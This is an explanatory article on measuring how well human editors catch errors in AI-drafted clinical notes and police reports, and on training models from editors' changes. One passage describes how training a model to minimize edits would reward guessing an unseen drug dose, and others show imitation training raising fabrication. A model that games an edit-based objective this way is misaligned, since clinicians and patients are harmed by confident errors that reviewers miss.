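The method's main weakness for this kind of work is that it treats an unedited draft as acceptable. Mirrokni and colleagues describe a confirmed response as "already correct". In the patient-message experiment, some physicians sent faulty drafts unedited, and EDIT would have recorded those drafts as needing no correction.

To check their labels, the researchers had an annotator review 200 of the answers. In 96.5% of cases, the annotator agreed with the benchmark on whether an edit was needed. But the annotator could see the correct answer, which a physician reviewing drafts can't, so the audit does not show that real editors would supply equally good labels.

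If editors miss errors, the algorithm learns which errors they notice. Suppose 30 of 100 visit notes leave out an important symptom, and editors catch 6 of these omissions. Another 100 notes include 10 with a misspelled drug name, and editors catch 9. The edit rate is 6% for the first group and 9% for the second, so an algorithm trained on these edits would send the second group to an expert first, although the first group contains three times as many errors.

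Tired or overly trusting editors would make this worse. Suppose the limit on unnecessary reviews is 50%, and editors start to confirm 70% of the drafts because they stopped reading closely. With the settings in the experiments, alpha would rise by 0.02 after each such batch. The algorithm would send fewer drafts as the editors became less reliable, and the model would seem, from the log, to have improved.

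Style edits cause the opposite problem. If a physician turns every paragraph into bullet points, all their drafts will have a high edit probability, and the algorithm would use the expert's time on that physician's formatting.

To reduce these problems, a hospital can record only corrections of clinical content and ask the expert to mark serious ones separately. It can also have an expert fully check a random sample of drafts, whatever their scores, against the recording or chart. If the expert finds a serious error in 5% of the sampled drafts that the algorithm would have skipped, the hospital can estimate that about 5% of all skipped drafts contain one, though the expert may miss some errors. The sample has to include drafts that a signer has already confirmed, because the algorithm wrongly learns to trust them.

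## Testing whether editors catch errors

An expert who fully checks drafts that a signer has already confirmed tests the signer as well as the model. Without such a test, a hospital has only the edit rate to go by, and the edit rate mixes two quantities:

*errors corrected = errors in the drafts × catch rate*

Suppose editors at two clinics each correct 60 errors in 1,000 drafts. The first clinic's drafts contained 80 errors, so its editors caught 75% and let 20 through. The second clinic's drafts contained 300 errors, so its editors caught 20% and let 240 through. Both edit logs would show the same number of corrections. Tracking that number over time doesn't help either, since a drop may mean better drafts or less careful editors.

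To separate the two, a hospital needs information from outside the log. It can plant errors, have someone independently look for real ones, or wait to see which errors cause trouble.

### Planting known errors

A seeded error is a known error that someone puts into a draft on purpose. Researchers have done this in laboratory studies, and a hospital could do it in daily work as follows:

1. Collect real errors that reviewers have found in the model's earlier drafts, and note the kind and seriousness of each.
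2. Choose new drafts at random and put one similar error into each, keeping a copy of the original wording.
3. When the editor tries to sign, record whether the planted error is still there.
4. Show the editor the planted error, restore the correct wording, and only then release the document.

An error counts as fixed only if the final text is right. An editor who replaces one wrong dose with another has noticed a problem but has not fixed it.

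Suppose a hospital plants 50 errors and editors fix 30 of them, a catch rate of 60%. With only 50 errors, luck matters, and the 95% interval runs from about 46% to 72%. Over the same period, the editors also fix 72 real errors. If they catch real errors at the same rate, the number of real errors in the drafts was about:

*72 ÷ 0.60 = 120*

About 48 real errors therefore got through. Repeating the calculation with the two ends of the interval gives a range of roughly 27 to 84. The true uncertainty is a little wider, because luck also affects how many real errors the editors fixed. It is wider still if a few people did most of the editing. For example, if one careless physician handled 20 of the 50 planted errors, the 60% reflects that physician's editing more than the hospital's as a whole.

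The interval narrows slowly as a hospital plants more errors. If editors catch about 60% of them, the hospital needs about 92 planted errors to estimate the catch rate to within 10 percentage points, and about 370 to estimate it to within 5. Even editors who fix all 50 of 50 planted errors could still be missing up to about 6% of such errors.

The estimate assumes that planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. If they are easier, the editors caught less than 60% of the real errors, and more than 48 got through. If the true rate were 40%, the drafts would have contained 180 real errors, and 108 would have reached patients. If planted errors are harder to spot than real ones, fewer than 48 got through. People who invent errors probably tend to make them too easy, because obvious errors are easier to think of than subtle ones, so hospitals should copy real errors where they can.

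The estimate also depends on the mix of errors. Suppose half of the 50 planted errors were false statements, of which editors fixed 20, and half were omissions, of which they fixed 10. The overall rate is still 60%. If the 72 real corrections consisted of 40 false statements and 32 omissions, the drafts contained about 50 false statements (40 ÷ 0.8) and 80 omissions (32 ÷ 0.4). Editors therefore missed about 58 of 130 errors, 10 more than the simple estimate. A hospital should calculate the rates separately, at least for omissions and for errors that could seriously harm someone.

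Planting errors also makes errors more common, which may make editors more alert than usual. If serious errors appear in 1% of ordinary drafts and a hospital plants them in another 10%, the test may overstate how well editors do in ordinary work. A lower rate avoids this but takes longer. A clinic that produces 300 notes a day and plants errors in 1% of them would need about 17 working days to plant 50.

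### Keeping planted errors out of the record

Airports have long tested their staff in this way. X-ray machines at many airports add pictures of weapons to the images of passengers' real bags, then display a message that the weapon was fictitious. The method is safe because the picture disappears and the weapon was never in the bag. The mammography researchers ran a similar test when they slipped known cancers into radiologists' ordinary work.

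A planted sentence is riskier than a projected picture because it stays in the document until someone removes it. The main safeguard is software that blocks the document's release while the planted error is still there, but editors can get around it. Some clinicians in the Swedish scribe study moved the note into the medical record and edited it there, so a planted error could have entered the record before the software checked for it. The block must therefore cover copying and exporting as well as signing.

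Automatically removing a planted error can fail as well. If a physician reads a false statement that the patient takes a blood thinner and cancels an injection in the plan, correcting the statement doesn't restore the injection. The physician has to reread the whole note after learning about the planted error, and the hospital has to check whether the physician placed any orders because of it. For drafts that need urgent action, or where one wrong word could be fatal, it is safer to plant errors in copies of old cases and have editors correct those in a separate session. However, editors would know they were being tested, so they would probably catch more errors than they usually do.

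Editors may also resent being tricked, especially if they are already behind on work. A hospital can reduce this resentment by telling them in advance that some drafts will contain planted errors, without saying which, and by showing them their results immediately. It should also promise not to use the results for discipline, since a physician who catches only two of five planted errors could easily have been unlucky.

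### A second reader who has not seen the draft

Real errors are a better test than planted ones if someone can find them. In a blind second reading, an expert works from the recording, images or chart without seeing the draft or the signed text. The expert lists the facts the document should contain, and someone then compares the list with both versions. The editor caught the errors that appear only in the draft and missed those that appear in both.

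Seeing either text first could hide the same omissions from the second reader as from the editor.

Second readers miss errors too, but a hospital can estimate how many. Suppose a second reader finds 40 errors in 100 drafts, and the editors had fixed 24 of them, or 60%. The editors had also fixed 12 real errors that the reader missed, for a total of 36. If they caught the same share of all errors, the drafts contained about 36 ÷ 0.60 = 60. The editors and the reader together found 52, which leaves about 8 that nobody found.

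The calculation is the same as for planted errors, with the reader's list in place of the planted ones. It assumes that errors the editor misses are no harder for the reader to find than any others. But both will tend to spot the obvious errors and miss the subtle ones, so the number of errors neither found is probably higher than 8. A third person also has to decide which differences are errors, because the audit of commercial scribes found that stricter or looser instructions could change the count enormously.

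The main drawback is the expert time required. If each note takes 15 minutes, 100 notes take 25 hours. A hospital could do this once or twice a year and use the errors it finds as models for planted errors, which take much less time to score.

### Waiting for consequences

Some errors are found later, when a pharmacist questions a dose, a patient reads the note and objects, or someone returns with a blood clot that was missed in a reply. A hospital should trace such cases back to the draft and check whether the model made the error and whether the editor changed that passage.

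These outcomes matter more than any test score, but they give a poor estimate of the catch rate. Most errors never cause visible harm, and an allergy missing from a note may go unnoticed for years until someone prescribes the drug. Patients can also do badly after an accurate note. Outcomes are most useful as a check on the other two methods. If editors catch 95% of planted errors while complaints about wrong notes keep rising, the planted errors are probably too easy to spot.

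Ferguson notes in *Concerns about AI-written police reports spur states to regulate the emerging practice* that more than 95% of American criminal cases rely on plea bargains, so there may never be an occasion to check a police report against what happened, and even serious errors may go unnoticed.

### Absurd sentences in police reports

The best-known case of a company selling planted errors as a safeguard also involves police reports. Axon, the largest supplier of body cameras to American police, makes Draft One, a program that drafts reports from camera audio. Draft One leaves bracketed gaps for details missing from the audio, and the officer must type their name under a statement that they have reviewed the text.

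Police departments can set Draft One to insert obvious errors. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) includes among its examples a sentence about an international spy network of "highly trained squirrels". The errors appear once the officer accepts the draft for editing, and the officer can't submit or copy the report until they are gone.

Few police departments seem to have wanted this. Stanley (2024), in *Police Departments Shouldn’t Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports*, quotes Axon's chief executive as saying the feedback was "not-great" and that "most agencies are saying no, they wouldn't use it". Stanley is an analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which opposes the software.

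Even where departments turn on Axon's setting, it can't measure what share of errors officers catch. An officer can spot an absurd sentence about a squirrel while skimming and still miss a false statement about a suspect. The software also refuses a report until every absurd sentence is gone, so every submitted report has a perfect score. The number of absurd sentences left at the first attempt to submit would be more informative, but the guide's list of logged events does not include failed attempts. The setting may still make officers open and skim the draft, which has some value.

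The software made a similarly absurd error in a real draft in Heber City, Utah. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Police Reports and Fair Trials* (2026), it picked up the film *The Princess and the Frog* playing in the background and wrote that the officer had turned into a frog. The article contrasts this with a report that says a suspect reached "into" his waistband when he actually reached "toward" it. That error is much harder to see and could help to justify a shooting. It would make a far better planted error than the squirrels, but a far more dangerous one if it stayed in the report. This could happen, since EFF, an American digital rights group, learned from records at a Colorado police department that a bug had let officers get around Draft One's safeguards at least three times.

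Draft One also has a setting that requires officers to change 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the words, which turns the edit rate into a target. Removing a planted absurdity doesn't count as a change, but moving words around does. An officer could therefore apparently satisfy the 10% rule for a 400-word draft by moving a 40-word passage, without correcting anything.

### Why nobody could audit the edits

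When EFF investigated Draft One in 2025, an outside auditor could not even calculate the edit rate, because the software discarded the first draft when the officer closed the window. An Axon product manager had told police and prosecutors that this was "by design", because the company did not want to create "more disclosure headaches" for its customers. The logs recorded that an officer had requested a draft and signed the statement, but not what the officer had changed.

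Some departments could not list the reports that had started as AI drafts. Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that it could not search for them. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, required a disclosure in each report, so it was able to find more than 3,000 by searching for the words "Draft One".

Axon's *FAQ* (2025) describes a program in which a language model compares each draft with the submitted report and summarizes the changes, with personal details removed. Axon uses the summaries to improve its drafts, and departments can withdraw from the program. Axon could therefore use the edits as training data at a time when a defense lawyer could not obtain the draft from the police.

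Supervisors who approve police reports are not a good substitute for an audit. The ACLU describes an experiment in which 92 experienced supervisors rated 80 reports, 20 of them drafted with Draft One. The supervisors could not tell which reports had used AI. They rated the AI-assisted reports as less accurate, by enough to move a typical report from the 50th to the 36th percentile. But these ratings reflect how accurate the reports seemed, not a count of errors against the recordings. Axon's *Draft One* study, with 24 experts, found the AI drafts better than officers' own reports in terminology and coherence, and similar in completeness, neutrality and objectivity. Neither study shows how many of the model's errors officers fix.

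### What California's law changed

California passed Senate Bill 524 in October 2025, effective January 1, 2026. Police must disclose the use of AI in a report, and the officer must sign to confirm that the facts are correct (AGORA, *California SB 524*). The department must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the official report. It must also keep an audit trail that identifies who used the AI and which footage the draft came from.

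The law does not require departments to keep intermediate drafts of a report. A police lobbying group quoted in KVPR's *New state law requires additional safeguards when police use generative AI* (2025) said an earlier version of the bill would have. The group had objected to the administrative burden and welcomed the narrower law.

A blind second reading needs only the first draft, the signed report and the footage. An auditor could watch the footage, list what happened, and then compare the list with both documents to see which of the model's errors the officer corrected. The auditor couldn't tell whether the officer read the draft closely or rewrote it in a hurry, but doesn't need to know that to measure the catch rate.

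Axon has since added a way to keep first drafts, which it planned to release in December 2025. The May 2026 user guide describes several limits:

- The setting is off by default, so each department has to turn it on.
- The software saves the draft as it was before the officer began editing. It doesn't save edited versions or any absurd sentences that it inserted.
- A department can have drafts deleted together with the footage. Axon warns against this where reports must outlast the footage, as a California department would otherwise lose drafts that the law requires it to keep.

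Officers can now dictate or type extra details before the software writes the draft. The log records that an officer did so, but Axon does not store what they said or typed. If the draft includes a detail that nobody mentions in the recording, such as a driver smelling of alcohol, an auditor can't tell whether the officer supplied it or the model invented it. A first draft is much less useful for judging a model when part of the model's input is missing.

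California departments have responded differently. Fresno's police were working with Axon on storing first drafts before the law took effect. An order from the San Diego Police Department (2025) barred officers from writing reports with AI programs the department had not approved. McWhinney (2026) reported in *San Diego Police Department Is Weighing Using AI to Write Police Reports* that the department asked companies for information about such software in July 2026. The head of the city's police union opposed the idea for now.

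No published audit appears to have used the new records to measure how often officers catch errors. Small departments would struggle to run one alone. About three-quarters of American police agencies have fewer than 25 officers, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement*, and few have technical staff. A state agency could pool a few drafts from each. However, departments outside California may not have kept their drafts. Utah requires disclosure and a signed accuracy check, but EFF lists keeping first drafts as a requirement only in California. SmarterArticles reports that Wyoming, where three departments were testing AI reports in August 2026, does not require departments to disclose AI use or keep drafts.

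### What to record for each draft

A hospital or police department that wants to test its editors has to start keeping records before the test, because it can't recover discarded drafts. The software should save these records automatically. Ferguson describes officers who pasted AI text into reports they presented as their own work, bypassing both the disclaimers and the audit trail.

| Record | What it helps to establish | How it can mislead |
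|---|---|---|
| Model version | Whether a change in corrections followed an update | A vendor may change the instructions to the model without changing the version number |
| What the model received | Whether the model invented a statement or copied someone's mistake | A transcript may differ from the recording |
| Draft as the editor first saw it | Which errors the editor had a chance to catch | Planted errors look like the model's own unless someone lists them separately |
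| Final text | Which errors remained | Someone may correct the document again after signing |
| Time open | Whether the editor had time to read the draft | An open window doesn't mean that anyone was reading |
| Sources opened | Whether the editor checked the recording, images or chart | A clinician may remember the visit well enough not to look |
| Editor | Whether training, experience or workload affects the catch rate | A few drafts per person are too few for a fair comparison |
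| Reason for each change | Whether the change fixed an error, added new information or altered the style | Busy editors may choose the first option on the list |

The time an editor has a draft open should be counted from when the draft appears on the screen, not from the first keystroke. The editor also needs to be able to open the sources. By default, Draft One lets users of a newly created type generate drafts from a transcript but not watch the footage.

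Recording the reason for a change is the only step that takes the editor's time. A menu with five choices, shown only when the editor alters a fact, a number or a diagnosis, would be less annoying than a question after every edit. The hospital could ask for a written explanation for a small random sample of changes.

These records will worry some editors, since a lawyer might ask why a physician spent 11 seconds on a note. A hospital should decide in advance who may see the records, including the recordings, and how long to keep them. If it deletes recordings after 30 days, a second reader has only that long to check the note against what the patient said.

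## What edits contain and how to train a model on them

A hospital can also train the next model on the drafts and signed texts it keeps for testing its editors. Whether training on them improves the model depends on why clinicians changed the drafts. Most of the detailed evidence on this comes from the University of California health systems at Davis and Irvine.

### What clinicians change and why

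In a pilot at UC Davis in July and August 2024, 31 volunteer physicians used an ambient scribe for 7,545 notes and left about one in seven of the measured drafts unedited. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* reports that they also rated 356 drafts of their own visits for errors, usually on the same day.

| Problem in the draft | Drafts affected | Drafts where it was serious (4 or 5 on a scale of 0 to 5) |
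|---|---|---|
| Something important left out | 18.0% | 2.0% |
| Something invented | 11.5% | 2.5% |
| Something said in the visit but wrongly included or attributed | 9.3% | 1.4% |
| Biased wording or selection | 1.1% | 0.6% |

Overall, 94.7% of the drafts had no serious error. The serious errors included an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not part of the plan, and a false statement that a patient had diabetes. The physicians relied on their memory of the visit, so they probably missed some errors. On the other hand, an "omission" was anything the physician would have included when writing alone, which is partly a matter of taste.

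The physicians found nothing wrong with 68% of the drafts they rated, but they edited 85% of the 960 drafts for which the vendor could supply edit counts. If the two samples are comparable, physicians edited at least 53% of all drafts despite finding no errors in them. Edits were typically small, with a median of 9.0% of words changed, but this varied by specialty as well as by physician. The median was 8.3% in family practice and 34.4% in otolaryngology (ear, nose and throat), although the otolaryngology figure is based on only 21 notes.

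At Irvine, Guo and colleagues found 1,804 changes in 314 sections of notes: 855 replaced words, 556 added them and 393 deleted them. Some edits corrected details that the conversation could have settled, such as whether a patient had stayed in the hospital or only visited the emergency department. Others added information that the model probably never had. For example, a hand surgeon replaced a general description with sensation test scores for particular fingers. Clinicians also cut patients' own theories and sometimes replaced them with checkable facts. One woman's belief that her thyroid condition explained her symptoms was replaced with her current dose of thyroid medication. Most ambient scribes can't read the patient's chart, so the model could have included that dose only if someone said it aloud.

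In the interviews at Irvine, 25 of the 30 clinicians told Guo and colleagues that they edited to add the detail expected in their specialty. Many such edits would be worth training any model on. One clinician asks patients about "black stool" but wants the note to use the medical term and say that the patient "denies melena".

Edits made for billing are riskier to learn from. A neurosurgeon has to document a certain number of weeks of physical therapy before an insurer will approve an operation. An oncologist has to list far more detail about a patient's consent than anyone would say during the visit. A model trained on the oncologist's signed notes could learn to write up a full consent discussion that never happened.

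Pooling everyone's edits also gives a few heavy editors a large influence. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* sorted 207 Irvine clinicians by how heavily they edited. The 28 heaviest editors reduced the number of everyday health terms by about 133 on average, and the 175 moderate editors by about 17. If every clinician contributed the same number of sections, those 28 people would account for more than half of the reduction. The remaining four clinicians changed nothing, so a developer who assumes every signed note is correct would treat all their drafts as perfect.

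The same study shows that teaching the model better vocabulary would save clinicians little work. Direct swaps, such as "hypertension" for "high blood pressure", accounted for about 1.2% of the everyday terms that clinicians deleted. Clinicians cut everyday terms by 28% and clinical terms by 29%, so they mostly wanted a shorter note.

### Five ways to learn from the same edit

The fictional neurologist's note from the beginning shows how the training methods differ. The draft listed "Keppra one pump BID" and described the patient's numbness as "due to" diabetes. In the signed note, these were changed to "Keppra 500 mg BID" and "likely due to".

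The simplest method is imitation, which developers call supervised fine-tuning. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after giving every possible next token a probability. The developer shows the model the transcript of the visit and adjusts it so that each token of the signed note becomes more probable. This method doesn't use the draft at all. In symbols, training maximizes the average of:

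*log π(y′ | x)*

Here *x* is what the model received, *y′* is the signed note, and *π* is the probability that the model gives to that note.

Because of the logarithm, raising a token's probability from 2% to 20% counts about 24 times as much as raising it from 90% to 99%. Training therefore has the most effect on words that the model could not predict. This is useful if someone said "500 milligrams" and the model got it wrong. But if the neurologist took the dose from the chart, the model had no way to predict "500" from the transcript, and training still teaches the model to write it.

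A preference pair uses both texts and tells the model only that the signed note is better than the draft. The usual training method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which maximizes:

*log σ(β × [log(signed now ÷ signed before) − log(draft now ÷ draft before)])*

"Signed now" is the probability that the model in training gives to the signed note, and "signed before" is the probability it gave before training started. The draft's terms are defined the same way. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may move from its starting point. If β is 1 and training doubles the probability of the signed note and halves that of the draft, the ratio of signed to draft grows fourfold and the value of σ rises from 0.5 to 0.8.

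The formula gives the same 0.8 if the signed note becomes half as probable and the draft an eighth as probable. The model is then less likely to write the signed note, even though its training score has improved. Small edits make this problem worse. *SYNFAC-EDIT* (2024) points out that the two texts share most of their words, so DPO rewards and penalizes many of the same tokens.

*Improving Summarization with Human Edits* (Yao, Schloss and Selvaraj, 2023) avoids this by aligning the two texts word by word. Its method, SALT, labels each word as kept, added or removed. In the neurologist's note, "Keppra" and "BID" are kept, "500 mg" and "likely" are added, and "one pump" is removed. Training makes the kept and added words more probable and the removed words less probable, and the developer can weight each group separately. On human edits, SALT worked better than DPO. But it treats every edit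 as a good example, so it would also teach the model an unsupported dose if an editor added one.

The expert can also leave the rewriting to the model. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), people highlighted the passages they liked or disliked in a model's answers and ticked reasons from a list. The model then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, from left to right, and each step produced a preference pair. The neurologist would mark "one pump" as inaccurate and "due to" as too certain. The first pair would compare the draft with a version that corrects the dose, and the second would compare that version with one that also softens "due to". Because the neurologist doesn't type the correct dose, the model has to find it in its sources, and it could still make one up.

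Marking up the answers took annotators little extra time. They needed 455 seconds to mark up and rank two answers, compared with 419 seconds to rank them only, and the marks produced about nine additional pairs. When human judges compared the trained models' answers, the model trained on the step-by-step rewrites scored 169 Elo points higher than the one trained on rankings, which means it would win about 73% of comparisons. The true gap could be anywhere from 4 to 247 points. A model trained only to imitate the final rewrites did no better than the untrained model.

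That experiment used a small model from Meta and answers about restaurant reviews, news, Wikipedia pages and AI papers. DPO sometimes failed completely on the step-by-step pairs, so CH-Wang and colleagues used a related method designed for texts that differ only slightly.

Finally, a developer can use edits without retraining the model. In *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024) had a system infer the preference behind a user's past edits and apply it to the next text it wrote. For the neurologist, the inferred preference might be "hedge statements about causes". Gao and colleagues tested the system on two tasks, with GPT-4 simulating the user.

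A written preference has an advantage over the other methods because the physician can read it and delete it if it is wrong. It also keeps one physician's taste for bullet points out of everyone else's drafts. Clinicians at Irvine asked for something similar, such as a way to tell the scribe to write less. But a written preference is mainly suited to style and can't supply the missing dose.

### A theory of learning from edits

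Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, worked out mathematically when imitation should do better than preference pairs. In their set-up, a model writes a draft from a given context, and the user edits it into a final text or leaves it alone. The developer first trains the model on a log of past edits. The model then writes for users again, and the aim is to minimize the total size of their edits.

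Each log entry gives three kinds of feedback. The final text is an example to imitate, the final text and the draft form a preference pair, and the edit distance is a score that the model can learn to reduce.

The theory describes an ideal model that stays fairly close to the starting model but favors drafts that need little editing. It then makes two assumptions about users:

- Users tend to edit toward the ideal. If the ideal model would write "likely due to" four times as often as "due to", then a user who sees "due to" is four times as likely to add "likely" as a user who sees "likely due to" is to delete it.
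- Whatever the draft says, the user has at least some chance, γ, of turning it into the ideal text in one go.

Together, these assumptions imply that each round of editing closes at least a fraction γ of the gap between the model's texts and the ideal ones. If γ is 0.2, the edited texts may still be 80% as far from the ideal as the drafts were. A model trained to imitate the edited texts can end up just as far from the ideal as they are, and more data will not close that gap.

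Training on preference pairs avoids this limit because it only requires the final text to be better than the draft. However, the log must cover the kinds of text the model will have to choose between, and the amount of data needed grows quickly when coverage is poor. Training on how much editing each draft needed also avoids the limit, and works best when the amount of editing follows a simple pattern and the starting model already writes good texts reasonably often.

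The main result is that no single method is best in every case. Imitation suits users who fix everything, and preference pairs suit users who fix a little at a time. The theorems give only upper limits on each method's error, so they suggest which method should do better but don't prove it.

Misra and colleagues tested the predictions on summaries and emails. One language model wrote the drafts and another played a user with hidden preferences such as "bullet points" or "brief". In the training logs, a thorough user enforced every preference, while a partial user enforced only some of them each time. The user in the final test was always thorough. The numbers below are the average amount of editing relative to the draft's length, so lower is better.

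| Training method | Summaries, thorough user in the log | Summaries, partial user in the log | Emails, thorough user in the log | Emails, partial user in the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preference pairs (DPO) | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both in one training run | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Several trained models, chosen by results | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

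Imitation did much worse on summaries when the log came from a partial user, as the theory predicts. Training on preference pairs gave erratic results, and one set of summaries came out worse than with no training. Combining the two methods in one run gave the best summaries, but hardly helped with emails when the log came from a partial user.

The last row of the table describes a cautious alternative. The developer trains several models by different methods, tries each on real requests, and increasingly uses whichever needs the least editing. In their worst cases, the two combined approaches fell behind the best method by almost the same amount. Learning from the cost was too hard to implement, so it remains untested.

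Minimizing edits is a flawed goal for clinical drafts because it doesn't necessarily make the model accurate. Suppose 60% of a clinic's Keppra patients take 500 mg and the model can't see the chart. If it leaves the dose blank, the physician has to fill it in every time. If it always writes "500 mg", 60% of the drafts need no change. Training would favor the guess, and physicians would have to notice the wrong dose in the other 40%.

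### Edits that the model's information did not support

Jeong and colleagues studied this danger in *Actionable Feedback* and estimated that more than 45% of edited notes contain an ungrounded edit. An automated tagger flagged 57% of 30,000 notes, and one of the researchers judged 80% of a sample of 20 to be correctly flagged. They multiplied these percentages to get their estimate. With so small a sample, chance alone could put the true figure anywhere from about 33% to 52%. The calculation also leaves out ungrounded edits in notes that the tagger didn't flag.

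To decide which edits are safe for training, they split each pair of texts into the smallest changes that each have a single reason, then classify each change in three ways.

| Question | Labels | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Does it alter the medical content? | Clinical or non-clinical | Correcting a dose, or turning a paragraph into bullet points |
| If so, does the information given to the model support it? | Grounded or ungrounded | A dose spoken during the visit, or one found only in the chart |
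| Would most clinicians make it? | Global or personal | Fixing a wrong diagnosis, or preferring "y.o." to "year old" |

An ungrounded edit may still be true, as the neurologist's 500 mg was.

No public collection of real drafts and clinicians' edits exists, so Jeong and colleagues built an artificial one from MIMIC-III, a public database of hospital records. It covers up to 5,821 hospital stays. For each stay, three small open models (Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama) drafted the part of the discharge summary that describes what happened in the hospital. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then edited each draft in place of a clinician, changing first the medical content and then the style to match the summary that a real clinician had written.

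The researchers trained each model to imitate the edited versions of its drafts, then compared it with the untrained model. The trained models wrote more like clinicians but made up more. Scores for matching the medical terms in clinicians' summaries rose from 0.229 to 0.359 for Gemma, from 0.253 to 0.380 for Qwen and from 0.290 to 0.363 for Llama. Ratings of how accurately the summaries reflect the patient's earlier notes, on a five-point scale, fell from 2.32 to 2.14 for Gemma, from 3.39 to 1.94 for Qwen and from 2.92 to 1.95 for Llama.

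If a hospital had judged the new model only by comparing its drafts with clinicians' notes, it would have seen a clear improvement. A hospital also has to check each statement in the drafts against the information the model received.

The remedy is to undo the ungrounded edits before training. GPT-5.5 tags every change, and each ungrounded one goes back to the draft's wording. With Qwen, the researchers also tried undoing only some of these edits. The accuracy ratings here are converted back to the five-point scale.

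| Training data for Qwen | Match with clinicians' medical terms (0 to 1) | Accuracy (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.253 | 3.39 |
| All edits | 0.380 | 1.94 |
| 30% of ungrounded edits undone | 0.382 | 2.21 |
| 50% undone | 0.372 | 2.40 |
| 75% undone | 0.376 | 2.72 |
| All tagged ungrounded edits undone | 0.371 | 3.32 |

Filtering barely reduced agreement with clinicians and restored nearly all of the lost accuracy. Gemma ended up more accurate than before training, at about 3.16.

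Filtering still helps if the tagger makes a moderate number of mistakes, as the researchers conclude, but undoing the last quarter of the tagged edits accounted for 0.60 of the 1.38 points that Qwen regained. A tagger that misses a quarter of the ungrounded edits could therefore leave much of the damage in place. When Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 did the tagging and filtering instead of GPT-5.5, Qwen's accuracy recovered only to about 2.85.

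### How far to trust the filter

Nurse practitioners with hospital experience checked several steps of the work. They reviewed 25 simulated edits and judged all of them reasonable. Eight of them then compared summaries from trained and untrained models for 10 hospital stays, looking only at whether the patient's notes supported the text. The untrained model did better than the model trained on all edits in eight of the 10 cases. The model trained without ungrounded edits did better than the untrained model in three cases, equally well in six and worse in one.

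The tagger was less impressive. It agreed with clinicians 75% to 80% of the time, depending on the drafting model, on whether an edit was grounded. That may be close to the best achievable, because the clinicians were unanimous on only about 64% of the statements they had labeled. On whether an edit was global or personal, the tagger matched the nurse practitioners in 13 of 25 cases, about the rate expected by chance. A stricter filter that also removed personal edits produced summaries that were better supported than the untrained model's in five cases but worse in four. Given these results, developers have little reason yet to use the global-or-personal label.

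The simulated edits were also much heavier than most real ones. Editing lengthened Qwen's drafts from an average of 107 words to 305, whereas physicians at UC Davis typically changed 9% of the words. Real edits contain fewer unsupported facts per note, so training on them might do less harm than the experiment suggests. Some simulated edits may have looked ungrounded only because the database lacked the note that would have supported them. GPT-5.5 both made and tagged the edits in the main experiment, which could have made tagging easier than it would be with real clinicians.

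Training on the summaries that clinicians wrote themselves also made all three models less faithful to the patients' records. Whether they edit a draft or write from scratch, clinicians include things that the model had no way of knowing, so the problem doesn't come from the editing process.

Five of the six researchers list an affiliation with Abridge, which sells the ambient scribe used by the clinicians interviewed at Irvine, and the sixth acknowledges the company's support for his lab. Abridge has an interest in showing that many edits don't reflect errors by its product, and in finding a safe way to train on those edits. Outsiders can't check the 45% estimate because the notes behind it are private. The training experiments are easier to check because they use a public database and open models.

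But they tested only imitation. Nobody seems to have compared imitation, preference pairs and word-by-word training on real clinical edits after removing the ungrounded ones.

### What filtering cannot repair

A filter checks only the passages that the editor changed. If a scribe invents a physical examination and the physician signs the note without noticing, the filter leaves the invention in the training data. The filter also misses a symptom that the draft left out and nobody put back.

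How much harm this does depends on the training method. Imitation and word-by-word training both treat the invented examination as correct and make it more likely next time, the latter because the sentence counts as kept text. With preference pairs, the sentence appears in both versions, so its effects largely cancel out. A draft that nobody changed provides no training signal, since the two texts are identical. Training based on how much the expert edited would treat the same draft as flawless.

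Training can still reduce errors overall, but it most reduces the kinds that editors already catch well. In an invented example, 1,000 drafts contain 100 false statements and 100 omissions. Editors fix 80 of the false statements and 40 of the omissions, so the signed notes contain 20 and 60. If the next model makes errors at the same rate as the notes it imitates, and editors stay equally careful, they will fix 16 false statements and 24 omissions in the next 1,000 drafts. Corrections fall by two-thirds, from 120 to 40, but errors that reach patients fall only by half, from 80 to 40. Of the 40 that remain, 36 are omissions.

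Undoing ungrounded edits can restore errors. If the neurologist's dose came from the chart, the filter changes "500 mg" back to "one pump" in the training text. The model then learns not to invent a dose, but it also learns to write nonsense. It would be better to write that the dose was not stated, or to leave the sentence out. The filter also can't detect whether a supported edit improved the draft, and some edits make a good draft worse.

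To find the uncorrected errors, someone has to compare a sample of signed notes with the recordings, as in the tests of catch rates. The developer can then add fully corrected versions of those notes to the training data, with extra weight on omissions. It is also sensible to leave out unedited drafts that no expert has checked, especially when training the model by imitation.

Ungrounded edits are still useful outside training, because they show what information the model lacks. If physicians keep adding doses from the medication list, the hospital could give the model access to that list. The same correction would then be supported by the model's information and safe to train on. Some clinicians at Irvine already supply missing information more simply, by saying it aloud. When a patient points to a rash, one of them says that it is on the right arm so the scribe can record it.

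## When the model is more accurate than the editor

If a hospital gives its model better information and trains it on well-chosen edits, fewer drafts will contain errors. The editor then has fewer errors to fix and more accurate text to change by mistake. Once the model is accurate enough, even a good editor can make the signed documents worse on average.

### Where editing starts to do harm

Suppose each draft answers one question, such as which disease a patient has, so that it is either right or wrong. Let *a* be the share of drafts that are right, *r* the share of wrong drafts that the editor makes right, and *s* the share of right drafts that the editor makes wrong. After editing:

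*final accuracy = a + (1 − a) × r − a × s*

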